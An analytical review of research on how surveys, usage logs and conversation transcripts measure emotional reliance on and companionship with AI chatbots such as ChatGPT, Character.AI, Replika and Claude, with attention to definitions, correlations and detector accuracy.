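Surveys sample people, but they ask about different things. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people chosen to match the British census. Of these, 33% said they had used AI for emotional purposes in the last year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. "Emotional purposes" covered companionship, emotional support and social interaction, so the 33% includes people who wanted comfort after a bad day but not a companion.

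These figures are easier to reconcile with the logs than they look. Among 100 adults who match them, if the 8% includes the 4%, four people might have about 30 emotional conversations a month each, four might have about four each, and another 25 might have one every two months. Those 25 would make up three-quarters of the people who answer yes to the survey, but only about 8% of the emotional conversations in a log would be theirs.

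The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, of whom 2,605 used chatbots, as Good Morning America reported. Pew asked about support and companionship separately, and Shimabukuro (2026) reports 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship.

In November 2026, Gallup published a larger survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 68% of respondents had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The match with the British 33% is a coincidence, because the British figure covers any emotional use among adults, while Gallup's covers only companionship among young people.

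*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), an Elon University survey, uses the broadest definition of "AI companion users". It includes anyone who used a chatbot such as ChatGPT and had done any one of seven things with AI in the past six months, one of which was to amuse or entertain themselves. This definition covered 27% of American adult internet users.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
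|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2,028 people in the UK | Companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the last year | 33% |
| Pew | 5,119 US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew | The same | Companionship | 4% |
| Gallup | Over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Use of AI as a companion | 33% |
| Rainie and Husser | 4,031 US adult internet users | Any of seven uses in six months, including entertainment | 27% |

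Entertainment was the most common of the seven uses in the Elon survey. Of the people who qualified, 66% had used AI to entertain themselves, 38% for advice on personal matters, 32% to discuss their feelings, 20% when they felt lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Among those who used chatbots least, 76% had used them for entertainment and 4% to discuss their feelings.

Multiplying these percentages by 27% gives shares of all adult internet users. About 10% had asked AI for personal advice, about 5% had used it when lonely, and about 2% had used it for romantic chat. The first two figures are close to Pew's 10% and 4%, although the questions were not identical. Much of the apparent disagreement between the American surveys therefore comes from different definitions of a companion user, and the two polls may have found much the same behaviour.

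Of the people Elon classed as companion users, 53% said they did not consider AI a friend, 31% said they did, and 15% said it was more complicated. One user wrote, "I don't have a relationship with AI and I don't want one." The 31% who considered AI a friend make up about 8% of adult internet users, which is still millions of people.

The claim often grew stronger as others repeated it. Newsday wrote that 27% of Americans turn to chatbots with "personal, emotional or social queries", though it added that the category included entertainment. Shimabukuro took the finding to claim that more than a quarter of adults online have "social or emotional relationships with software". But someone who only asked a chatbot for a few limericks does not have a relationship with it. Gault's article blurs a similar distinction, saying in one place that 33% of young people "had an AI companion" and in another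 that they had used AI as one.

### Three measures of companionship on one service

Surveys can get different results because different people answered them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this problem in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, by measuring companionship in three ways within one group. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters such as fictional heroes, therapists and romantic partners.

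| Measure | What counted as companionship | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated main use | Choosing "social/relational" as the primary reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of 1,131 users |
| Free description | Describing the relationship with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" | 51.0% of 1,131 users |
| Donated chats | At least one conversation that software classed as companionship | 92.9% of 237 users |

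The question about main use allowed only one answer. Someone who goes to Character.AI mostly for fun and sometimes for comfort would choose "entertainment", and the data would not record the comfort. The same problem occurs with general-purpose chatbots. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 84.4% of ChatGPT users named productivity as their most frequent use, but this figure doesn't show how many of them also talked to it about their problems.

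The free description let people mention several things, so "friend and tool" counted as both companionship and productivity. Of those who had not chosen companionship as their main use, 46.8% still described the relationship in companionship terms. But the question may have prompted these answers. According to the supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), it asked for "a few keywords (e.g., friend, system, partner, tool)". Two of these four examples count as companionship, so respondents who just copied an example could have been counted as companionship users. The word "partner" might also describe the character the chatbot was playing rather than how the user felt about it.

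The donated chats gave the highest figure partly because one companionable conversation was enough for a donor to be counted. The 237 donors shared 4,664 conversations, or about 20 each. If one conversation in eight had been companionable, and these had been spread at random, 93% of people with 20 conversations would have had at least one. In the same way, a small share of Claude conversations can involve a large share of Claude users.

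Companionship themes appeared in far more than one in eight of the donated conversations. The software found emotional and social support in 80.3% of them and romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%. Stanford's news article about the study, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), says that more than 80% of the conversations "revolved around" emotional and social support. That overstates the finding, because the two percentages add up to well over 100%, so many conversations must have contained both themes.

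The themes also mixed fiction with real life. In one of the supplement's examples of emotional and social support, the user talks about a difficult childhood and neglectful parents. In another, the user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy and play a part in an ongoing conflict, which reads like a fantasy scene. Human checkers agreed with the software's classifications 93% of the time, but agreement about a conversation's content doesn't show whether the user or an invented character needed the support. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that role-play can produce companion-like talk as part of a story, without any lasting relationship.

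The donors were also more willing than other participants to tell chatbots personal things, and they had lower well-being. They chose which conversations to share, for a $20 bonus. The 92.9% figure comes from a self-selected fifth of the sample, all regular users of a service built around characters, so it would be a mistake to apply it to ChatGPT or Copilot users.

The one consistent result across all three measures was that companionship use went with lower well-being. Because the study looked at people at a single point in time, it cannot show which came first. *Living with AI Companions* later took up that question.

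## What the frequency and length of use reveal

People tend to spend time with those they care about, so hours of use seem a more direct sign of a bond with an AI than conversation topics. Researchers can test whether time spent together reflects closeness in human relationships by asking both people how close they are, but with a chatbot only the user can answer.

### Contact and closeness between people

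The psychologists Berscheid, Snyder and Omoto published a questionnaire called the Relationship Closeness Inventory in 1989. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Relationship Closeness*, it treats closeness as interdependence, which shows in what two people do each day, rather than as a feeling. It has three parts:

- frequency, or how much time the two people spend alone together;
- diversity, or how many different kinds of activity they share;
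- strength, or how much one person influences the other.

A revised version, Carnegie Mellon University's *Relationship Closeness Inventory*, asks how many hours and minutes per day, on average, the respondent spent alone with the other person in the past week, with separate answers for morning, afternoon and evening. It then asks whether the week was typical. Without that question, a man whose wife was away on business that week would seem distant from her.

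Time spent is only one of the three parts of closeness, and it can differ from the other two, the range of activities and the strength of influence. A programmer who works with a coding assistant for five hours a day would score high on frequency but low on the other two, because he uses it for one kind of task and doesn't consult it about his life. A woman who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes each evening, and lets it decide whether she should leave her husband, would score low on frequency and high on strength. If closeness were measured only in minutes, the programmer would appear to have a much closer relationship with AI than she does.

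Phones allowed researchers to compare records of people's contact with what they said about their relationships. For *Mobile Phone Data for Inferring Social Network Structure*, Eagle, Pentland and Lazer (2008) analysed 330,000 hours of data from the phones of 94 people and asked the same people about their relationships. Their later paper, *Inferring friendship network structure by using mobile phone data*, identified 95% of friendships from the phone data alone.

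That result is impressive for behavioural data, but it depended on when and where people were near each other and on their pattern of calls, not on total hours together. Two officemates may spend forty hours a week near each other and never meet outside work, while two friends may see each other only on Saturday nights. The researchers also had the participants' own answers, so they knew which patterns belonged to friends.

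In *You Never Call, You Never Write* (2015), Wiese and colleagues tested more directly whether the amount of contact indicates how close people are. They collected call and text logs from 36 people and asked them how close they were to their contacts. Frequent or long communication usually indicated a strong tie, but little communication did not reliably indicate a weak one, so it was often impossible to tell strong ties from weak ones using the logs. For example, a woman may rarely text the sister she lives with, and old friends may speak only twice a year.

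Frequent contact between people often indicates a close relationship, but infrequent contact does not mean the relationship is distant. The same should be true of infrequent AI use, since someone may turn to a chatbot only on the worst nights of the year and value it greatly. Heavy use, however, is probably a less reliable sign of closeness with AI than frequent contact is between people. A long phone call requires two people who are willing to give up the time, and most people do not call a friend dozens of times a day for help with routine work. A chatbot is always available, so long hours with it reflect only what the user wants, which may be practical help with tasks such as correcting spreadsheets.

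### The heaviest users of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab carried out the largest test of whether heavy chatbot use goes with emotional use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check over 3 million ChatGPT conversations for affective cues, which are signs of emotion or of a personal relationship. They first used the model to flag conversations that suggested loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence or concerns about self-esteem. They then used it to check the flagged conversations for 20 more specific cues, such as a user expressing affection or the chatbot calling the user "honey".

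The researchers compared heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk with ChatGPT aloud, with a random sample of the mode's users. On at least one day, each heavy user had been among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages. The heavy users' conversations contained every type of cue more often, and some types, such as pet names, more than twice as often.

The cues were spread very unevenly among the heavy users. The researchers looked more closely at about 6,000 of them who spoke mostly English. For most types of cue, the majority of these people showed it in almost none of their conversations, often less than 1%. Only the top tenth showed it regularly, and a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each cue, so the top tenth was not always the same people. Heavy use made emotional use more likely, but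 most of the heaviest users of the voice mode showed little sign of it.

A survey by Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern. It drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users, through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website. Heavy users were slightly more likely than other respondents to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking to people face to face. They also reported slightly more distress at changes to its voice or personality. But only a minority of either group held the first two views, and the differences were small given that the groups were chosen because their use differed so much. Respondents chose whether to answer, so the results may not represent all users.

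Among about 400 heavy users who answered the survey and spoke mostly English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more affective cues in their conversations. The text of the conversations therefore revealed something about how users saw the relationship that the number of messages did not.

If bonds grew steadily with use, the cues should have become more common as heavy users kept talking to ChatGPT. To test this, Phang and colleagues took each person with at least 14 days of use and fitted a straight line to their daily share of conversations with a given cue. Most of the lines were flat or sloped downward. A small group showed more cues over time, but the researchers knew too little about these people to tell whether the increase came from using the chatbot or from something else in their lives, such as a bereavement.

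### The four-week trial

Observation of this kind cannot show whether heavy use changes people, so the same team ran an experiment, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 completed the study.

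The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT: text, a neutral voice, or a more emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person one of three kinds of conversation. Some received a personal prompt each day, such as a request for help reflecting on what they were grateful for. Others received an impersonal prompt, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

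The team used questionnaires to measure four outcomes: loneliness, contact with family and friends (on the Lubben scale), emotional dependence, and problematic use. Emotional dependence covered distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

What the results can show depends on who decided what each person did:

| Comparison | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text or one of two voices | Researchers, at random | No significant effect on the four outcomes |
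| Personal, impersonal or open conversation | Researchers, at random | No significant effect on the four outcomes |
| More or fewer minutes a day | Participants | Heavier users were lonelier, saw less of other people, and had more dependence and problematic use |
| Start and end of the study | Nobody, as everyone used ChatGPT | Slightly less loneliness and less contact with people |

The first two rows come from the abstract of a revised version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. In the original version, Fang and colleagues reported that people in the voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than people in the text group who used ChatGPT for the same number of minutes. That comparison is hard to interpret because the type of chatbot people were assigned affected how long they talked. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a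 day and the engaging-voice group 6.16, so someone who talked for five minutes a day was an above-average user in the text group but a below-average user in the engaging-voice group. Matching people on minutes therefore means comparing groups that were no longer formed by random assignment alone.

People tend to quote the third row, but it shows only a correlation, because participants chose how far to go beyond the required five minutes. Among those in the highest tenths by total time, contact with other people fell significantly, and dependence and problematic use rose significantly. Among people who could talk about anything, casual conversation and small talk made up a larger share of use as total time increased, which fits the idea that some of the heaviest users wanted company. Phang and colleagues concluded that total time predicted emotional engagement with the model better than any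 other factor they found.

However, the relationship was weak for individuals. The correlation between time spent with ChatGPT and change in contact with other people was −0.22, so a straight-line relationship accounts for only about 5% of the variation in either measure (the square of −0.22). The range of use was also narrow. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the trial can't show what happens to people who talk to a chatbot for four hours every night.

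The changes in the fourth row cannot be attributed to ChatGPT, because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season might explain them.

Random assignment did provide one indirect test of the effect of time. The engaging voice led people to talk for about 40% longer than text did, but the groups did not differ significantly in dependence or loneliness. If extra minutes strongly increased dependence, the engaging-voice group should have been more dependent. This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference in time was less than two minutes a day and a voice may have its own effects that offset those of the extra time.

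The trial also shows that correlations in ordinary use can be misleading about cause. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more affective cues. Yet in a preliminary sample of almost 400,000 ordinary conversations, most of these cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. Similarly, people who are already lonely or dependent may choose to talk for longer.

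Part of the link between time and affective cues may come from how the cues were counted. In the trial, the software flagged a whole conversation if it found a cue in any message. If it wrongly flagged 1% of messages, it would flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 45% of sixty-message conversations that contained no real cue. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and adjust for it in an appendix. The bias would not affect the questionnaires on dependence and loneliness.

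### Loneliness, work and habit

People may talk to a chatbot a lot because they are lonely, and the trial found slight evidence of this. Participants who had less contact with family and friends at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in use). Longer use was in turn associated with a fall in contact. But people who started with little contact had, on average, slightly more of it by the end, so these results don't mean that the most isolated participants became still more isolated.

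These three findings are compatible because the correlations are so weak that one need not follow from the others. The people whose contact fell were mostly not those who had started with the least. Phang and colleagues also point to regression to the mean. Someone who fills in a questionnaire during an unusually solitary week will probably score closer to their usual level a month later, whatever they do with a chatbot.

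*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Loneliness seemed to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and this use seemed to make them lonelier over time. If so, high total hours would be partly a result of loneliness and partly a cause of it, and we could not separate the two from the total alone.

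For *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Some lonely users gained social confidence, while others were at risk of becoming more isolated.

Work is a more ordinary reason for heavy use. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 American adults about how often they used AI and what for. Frequency of use correlated at 0.59 with practical purposes, such as finishing tasks faster, and at 0.47 with emotional purposes, such as managing feelings. Frequency therefore has poor discriminant validity as a measure of emotional involvement, since it tracks practical use at least as well. People who had been lonelier a year earlier used AI slightly less often, though the difference was not statistically significant.

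People can use AI often out of habit, rather than because of loneliness or work. Many people check the weather several times a day without feeling anything for the weather app. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games such as Wordle, an activity that hardly anyone would call a relationship. Participants were asked to do this for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and they sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof.

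During the study, the two groups were almost identical in how often they took part. The chatbot group did its task on 6.60 days a week and the word-game group on 6.62, which is no surprise, as participants earned bonuses for regular use. Four weeks after the study ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked who had carried on:

| | Chatbot | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the follow-up | 65 | 65 |
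| Carried on after the study | 14 (22%) | 40 (62%) |
| Still doing it four weeks later | 6 (9%) | 26 (40%) |

Once the payments stopped, people were much more likely to keep playing the word games than to keep using the chatbot. This is more plausibly because a short daily puzzle easily becomes a habit than because the players were more attached to Wordle than the others were to a chatbot designed as a companion. The three weeks of daily chatting also had no significant effect on loneliness or social health compared with the games.

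The result is limited as evidence about companion users because the participants had not sought out Replika, and people who download it for companionship may be far more likely to keep using it. Some of the word-game players may have enjoyed such puzzles for years. Guingrich and Graziano also relied on participants' own reports of what they did afterwards. But the trial shows that daily use for three weeks can leave most people with no wish to continue, and that people can keep up an activity without any bond to it.

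Heavy use may be a poor way to find people who are attached to an AI, even when heavy users are much more likely than others to be attached. Suppose that 30 of a service's 1,000 users are attached to it, and that half of those 30 are among its 100 heaviest users. A heavy user would then have a 15% chance of being attached, nine times the chance for anyone else. A company that treated all 100 as attached would be wrong about 85 of them and would miss the other 15 attached users. Time spent is no better a guide to who would benefit from stopping. When Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI, participants' earlier daily use did not predict who benefited.

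### Motive and amount

If the same number of hours can come from loneliness, work or habit, it may be more useful to ask people why they use AI than how long they use it. Suh and colleagues tested this with data from August 2024 on four types of motives: getting information or improving one's abilities, entertainment, relieving loneliness, and escaping stress or responsibilities. In August 2025, they asked the same people about problematic use, with statements such as "I suffer from sleep deprivation due to excessive use of AI conversational agents."

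All four motives predicted problematic use a year later. The combined strength of people's motives had a correlation of 0.55 with problematic use and accounted for 30% of the variation in it. How often people used AI had a correlation of 0.44 (19% of the variation), even though the second survey measured it alongside problematic use, a year after the motives. Emotional purpose had the highest correlation, at 0.69 (48%). The second survey measured it with two questions about whether people used AI to manage their feelings and to overcome difficulties.

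Suh and colleagues then estimated how much of the link between motive and problematic use ran through emotional purpose, and how much through frequency. The method, called mediation analysis, splits the total link into two parts:

total = *a* × *b* + *c*′

Here *a* is the strength of the link from the earlier motive to the intermediate factor, *b* is that of the link from the factor to problematic use, and *c*′ is that of the link from the motive to problematic use after accounting for the factor. With emotional purpose as the intermediate factor, *a* was 0.58, *b* was 0.55 and *c*′ was 0.22. The indirect part (*a* × *b*) was therefore about 0.32 of the total 0.54, or 60%. With frequency as the intermediate factor, the indirect part was about 0.10, or 18%.

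The pattern held even for people who mainly wanted information or help with tasks. This motive also predicted problematic use, but emotional purpose accounted for almost all of the link. A student who starts using a chatbot to revise for exams and a year later turns to it whenever she panics about them would fit this pattern, though her total hours might hardly change. But the researchers did not ask about purpose in 2024, so they cannot show that anyone moved from practical to emotional use.

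The study's design favours purpose over amount of use as an explanation for problematic use. The researchers measured purpose and problematic use in the same survey, so problematic use may have led people to emotional use rather than the other way round. The two questionnaires also overlap, because one statement about problematic use concerns turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Suh and colleagues repeated the analysis without that statement, and emotional purpose still accounted for a significant part of the link. The frequency measure was cruder. It recorded how often people used their most-used AI service, and its highest answer was "multiple times per day", so it could not distinguish three quick questions from six hours of conversation.

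Problematic use was also rare. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint. The study therefore mostly compares people who had few problems with people who had almost none. Frequency still had a small link with problematic use after the researchers accounted for purpose. Heavy use may well deserve a closer look, but it does not meet the criteria for addiction on its own.

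The participants had all taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024, which provides a rare test of what happens when people are told to use AI more. Some had used AI as they normally would, while others had talked to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day. According to Guingrich and Graziano, the second group became more attached to the chatbot during the five weeks but no more dependent on it. A year later, Suh and colleagues found no significant difference in problematic use between the groups, whose average scores were 1.68 and 1.52. Only 69 and 45 people remained in the groups, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the assigned emotional use did not have the large, lasting effect that one might fear from the correlations.

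### Reported and recorded use

Fang and colleagues estimated minutes of use from conversation records, while Suh and colleagues asked people how often they used AI. The two methods can give quite different answers. Parry and colleagues (2021) combined studies that measured use of digital media, such as phones and social networks, by both questionnaire and log. The correlation between reported and logged use was about 0.38, which means that reported use accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use.

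A correlation of 0.38 between reported and true use means that reports are a poor guide even to which people use a device more. It doesn't mean that people were right 14% of the time. If everyone reported exactly twice their true use, the correlation would be 1 even though every answer was wrong. Most of this evidence predates chatbots, and people may be better or worse at estimating their chatbot use.

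Memory is one likely reason for the gap. In their phone study, Eagle and colleagues found that how accurately people reported their contact with others depended on how recent and memorable the contact was. Someone who asks a chatbot twenty quick questions a day and once had a long talk with it about her father's death may remember the talk and forget most of the questions. She would then overstate the emotional share of her use in a survey.

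Inaccurate self-reports can hide a real link between AI use and dependence. Suppose that actual use correlates at 0.50 with dependence and at 0.38 with reported use. If the errors in people's reports are unrelated to dependence, reported use will correlate with dependence at only 0.50 × 0.38 = 0.19. A researcher who relied on the survey would find less than 4% shared variation instead of 25%. The weak link that Banks found between reported hours and companionship may partly reflect such errors.

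The errors can also exaggerate the link between use and problems. People who worry about their use may notice and report more of it, so reported use would rise with reported problems even if actual use did not. Parry and colleagues found that questionnaires on problematic media use agreed even less with logs than simple estimates of use did. A person who feels out of control may therefore have an ordinary log, and researchers who want to know how use relates to such feelings need both logs and questionnaires from the same people.

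## What the text of conversations reveals

The text of a conversation can reveal what its time, topic and length don't. If a nurse and a man who lives alone both ask a chatbot about their health at 1 a.m., the nurse might mention her patients, and the man might write that he has spoken to nobody since the weekend. Researchers in two 2026 studies looked for remarks like his. In one study, they read 114 transcripts closely, and in the other, they used software to sort 1.5 million conversations without reading them.

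### Overreliance and harm in donated transcripts

Nguyen and colleagues studied transcripts donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They used earlier research to list 14 behaviours that may point to emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of relational harm, such as distress or loss of autonomy. Keeping the lists separate let them measure how often the behaviours and the harm occurred together. If they had counted calling a chatbot a friend as harm in itself, that behaviour would have coincided with harm every time by definition.

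Three to five team members read each transcript and labelled each of the user's messages. They kept a label if the majority agreed on it. They counted distress as harm only if the AI caused or worsened it, so telling the chatbot about a miserable day at work did not count.

At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 1,243 of the users' 12,726 messages (9.8%). Harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%). The examples in the table are illustrations, not quotations. The last column gives the best software detector's score, from 0 to 1.

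| Behaviour | Example | Transcripts | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a real companion | "You're a friend to me, not a program." | 58 | 0.70 |
| Sharing private life | "My parents argue every night and it's wearing me down." | 35 | 0.85 |
| Trusting its personal advice | "You're a good judge of people. Should I leave him?" | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depending on it for comfort | "You're the one who calms me when I panic." | 16 | 0.78 |
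| Deferring to it about feelings | "Tell me whether I'm right to be angry." | 13 | 0.93 |
| Catching emotions from it | "What you just wrote made me cry." | 9 | 0.91 |
| Distress when it drops its role | "Why are you suddenly so formal with me?" | 8 | 0.77 |
| Hurt after a conflict with it | "You pushed me away, and it hurts." | 6 | 0.78 |
| Calling it irreplaceable | "Nobody else understands me as you do." | 5 | 0.96 |
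| Having no need to talk to others | "Since I met you, I don't bother with my friends." | 5 | 0 |
| Feeling less alone | "I'm not so lonely when we talk." | 4 | 1.00 |
| Making it part of one's identity | "I wouldn't be who I am without you." | 3 | 0.91 |
| Fear of losing it | "What if the next update changes you?" | 2 | 0.96 |
| Compulsive return | "I deleted the app again, and here I am." | 1 | 0 |

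The first two rows account for much of the 63.2% figure. Replika and Character.AI offer companions and characters to talk to, so users unsurprisingly treated the chatbot as a companion in half of the transcripts. One transcript was counted because the user asked the chatbot about its life as a spy and offered to listen. Nguyen and colleagues stress that companionship, trust and disclosure are not harmful in themselves. Users depended on the chatbot for comfort in 16 transcripts (14%), and even that label covered people who only said that talking had brought them relief.

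The labels were also concentrated in a few intense relationships. Five transcripts accounted for 755 of the 1,243 labelled messages, while the median among the 72 transcripts with any overreliance behaviour was four.

Harm usually meant painful feelings. One man told Replika that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him, and when it asked his name, he wrote that he was heartbroken and that it wasn't listening. Other cases are debatable. A woman who had cheated on her partner asked a chatbot why she always wanted to cry when she talked about it. The researchers treated her sadness as relational harm, though her guilt would explain it at least as well.

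At least 60 of the 72 transcripts with overreliance behaviours contained no visible harm. The overlap in the others is partly due to how the categories were defined, because dependence counts as both an overreliance behaviour and a harm. Depending on the chatbot for comfort coincided with harm 25 times, and in 11 of these the harm was "dependency". These co-occurrences are therefore weak evidence that reliance leads to harm.

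### Language models as detectors

A company can't have five people read every conversation, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could reproduce their labels. They used three models with downloadable weights (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7), which they could run without sending intimate conversations to an outside company. For each behaviour, the model received a definition, one message from a user, and up to five messages on either side of it. The model then labelled the message as showing the behaviour or not. In some runs it also received seven worked examples from other users.

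The researchers scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines two others. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour, and recall is the share of messages with the behaviour that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In each test, one message in five showed the behaviour. A detector that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time, but its recall and F1 score would be 0. One that always answered "yes" would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.2, for an F1 score of 0.33. The best detector of people sharing their private lives had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.91, for an F1 score of 0.85.

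Nguyen and colleagues called a detector satisfactory if its F1 score was at least 0.70 and the average of that score and the equivalent score for messages without the behaviour was at least 0.80. Twelve of the 14 behaviours had a detector that met both conditions. The detector for treating the AI as a real companion only just passed, probably because affection and concern for a chatbot look much like ordinary friendly talk.

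The results are promising, but they overstate how well the detectors work. For each behaviour, the researchers tried 24 combinations of model, instructions and settings, and judged how well it could be detected by the combination that did best on the test. Some of the highest scores also come from very few people. Only four transcripts contained a user who felt less alone, and GLM found every instance in the test but Kimi found none. The behaviours were also far more common in the tests than in real conversations, where false alarms would make up a larger share of what a detector flags.

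### Compulsive return and withdrawal from others

No detector found any instance of compulsive return or of having no need to talk to others, the two behaviours closest to what most people mean by dependence. This is weak evidence about how well the detectors work, because the transcripts contained only one instance of compulsive return and five of having no need for others. Human readers also found compulsive return hard to judge, with agreement of 0.53 (1 would be perfect) compared with a median of 0.73 for all the overreliance behaviours.

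Even a perfect detector could find these behaviours only if users wrote about them. Compulsive return means trying to stop, failing, and going back despite the consequences, but the attempt to stop happens away from the chatbot. A four-day gap in a dated transcript might be a failed attempt to quit or a camping trip. Someone who stops answering friends' calls may never mention it to the chatbot.

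Most of the transcripts were also too short to show whether people kept coming back. Of the 130 people with usable transcripts before the researchers removed role-play, 63 had usable dates. Their median history spanned 0.1 days (about 2.4 hours) and two sessions. The averages were much higher, at 92 days and 28 sessions, because a few people had very long histories.

Suppose a dependent user admits to being dependent in one session out of 20, at random. The chance that a transcript of two sessions contains an admission is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. With 28 sessions, it is 76%. That nearly all the transcripts show no compulsive return is therefore poor evidence that the donors could stop when they liked.

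People may also be more candid about their chatbot use when they talk to other people. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that software had judged relevant to teenagers. The posts described emotional dependence, chatbots replacing friends, and disruption to schoolwork. The researchers had told their software to look for passages about dependence and difficulty stopping, so the posts can't show how common these problems are, but they do show that users can describe them clearly when they have a reason to. A teenager who wants advice on quitting has more reason to ask other users than to ask the chatbot.

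### Attachment and reliance in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service, which they sampled at random from one week in December 2025. Their main subject was disempowerment, by which they mean that a conversation leads someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. They also measured attachment and reliance, which they expected to make disempowerment more likely. The analysis had three stages:

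1. A small language model removed conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones. This left 110,233, or about 7%.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on attachment, reliance and five other scales.
3. The model summarised the behaviour it had found, and software grouped similar summaries into clusters, so that researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's conversation.

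The rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Level | Attachment | Rate | Reliance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Pleasant routines, with self-worth intact | About 1 in 150 | Habitual checking, or discomfort without the AI | About 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | Strong bond that takes the place of a relationship | 1 in 450 to 500 | Difficulty functioning without the AI, and distress when it is unavailable | 1 in 450 to 500 |
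| Severe | Sense of self bound up with the AI | 1 in 1,200 | Inability to get through the day without it | 1 in 2,500 |

These rates are far below the 63.2% in Nguyen and colleagues' study, but the two results are compatible. Most people who ask Claude to fix a spreadsheet have no reason to express affection. Each of Sharma and colleagues' cases was a single conversation, whereas a donated transcript could cover months. And a user who told a chatbot about family troubles would count toward Nguyen and colleagues' 63.2% without showing even mild attachment by Sharma and colleagues' measure. Even so, on a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,200 would mean about 83,000 a day with signs of severe attachment.

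To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is fairly easy, because a rater who answered "mild" to everything would do so for every rating except "severe". Agreement was better for attachment and reliance than for most of the other scales. But small errors can greatly change the severe rates. If the model rated one in ten cases of moderate reliance as severe, those mistakes would make up roughly half of the reliance cases it rated severe.

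The clusters describe the rated conversations in more detail. In one, users told Claude they had no one else to talk to, or that they could not tell any real person what they were telling it. Some used it for up to eight hours a day. About half of the people in this cluster said the pattern was a problem but continued anyway, which comes close to the definition of problematic use. In a more severe cluster, people in suicidal crises refused to call a helpline or speak to a person, and kept talking to Claude.

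In another cluster, users asked for the same reassurance again and again, for instance about their health or a relationship, and kept asking after promising to stop. Some wrote that they couldn't help it. This kind of compulsion can be visible within a single conversation because the attempt to stop and the failure both happen in the chat.

The clusters are weaker evidence than the conversations because a language model wrote the cluster descriptions, and Sharma and colleagues found during development that some were not entirely faithful to the text. The researchers also did not link conversations by user, so they could not tell whether someone who called Claude their only outlet in one conversation mentioned spending time with friends in another.

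### Role-play that looks like love or grief

A user who writes "Please don't leave me" may be afraid of losing the chatbot, or may be writing as a character in a role-play. The words alone may not show which. Nguyen and colleagues therefore removed the 41 of their original 155 transcripts, about a quarter, that consisted only of role-play.

Some fiction remained in the transcripts. One of the 12 people whose transcripts contained harm was acting out jealousy and arguments in a fictional break-up, with a chatbot playing the ex-partner. Another was exploring an imagined flirtation. The harm was real if these users felt what they wrote, but they could have written equally anguished messages while enjoying the drama.

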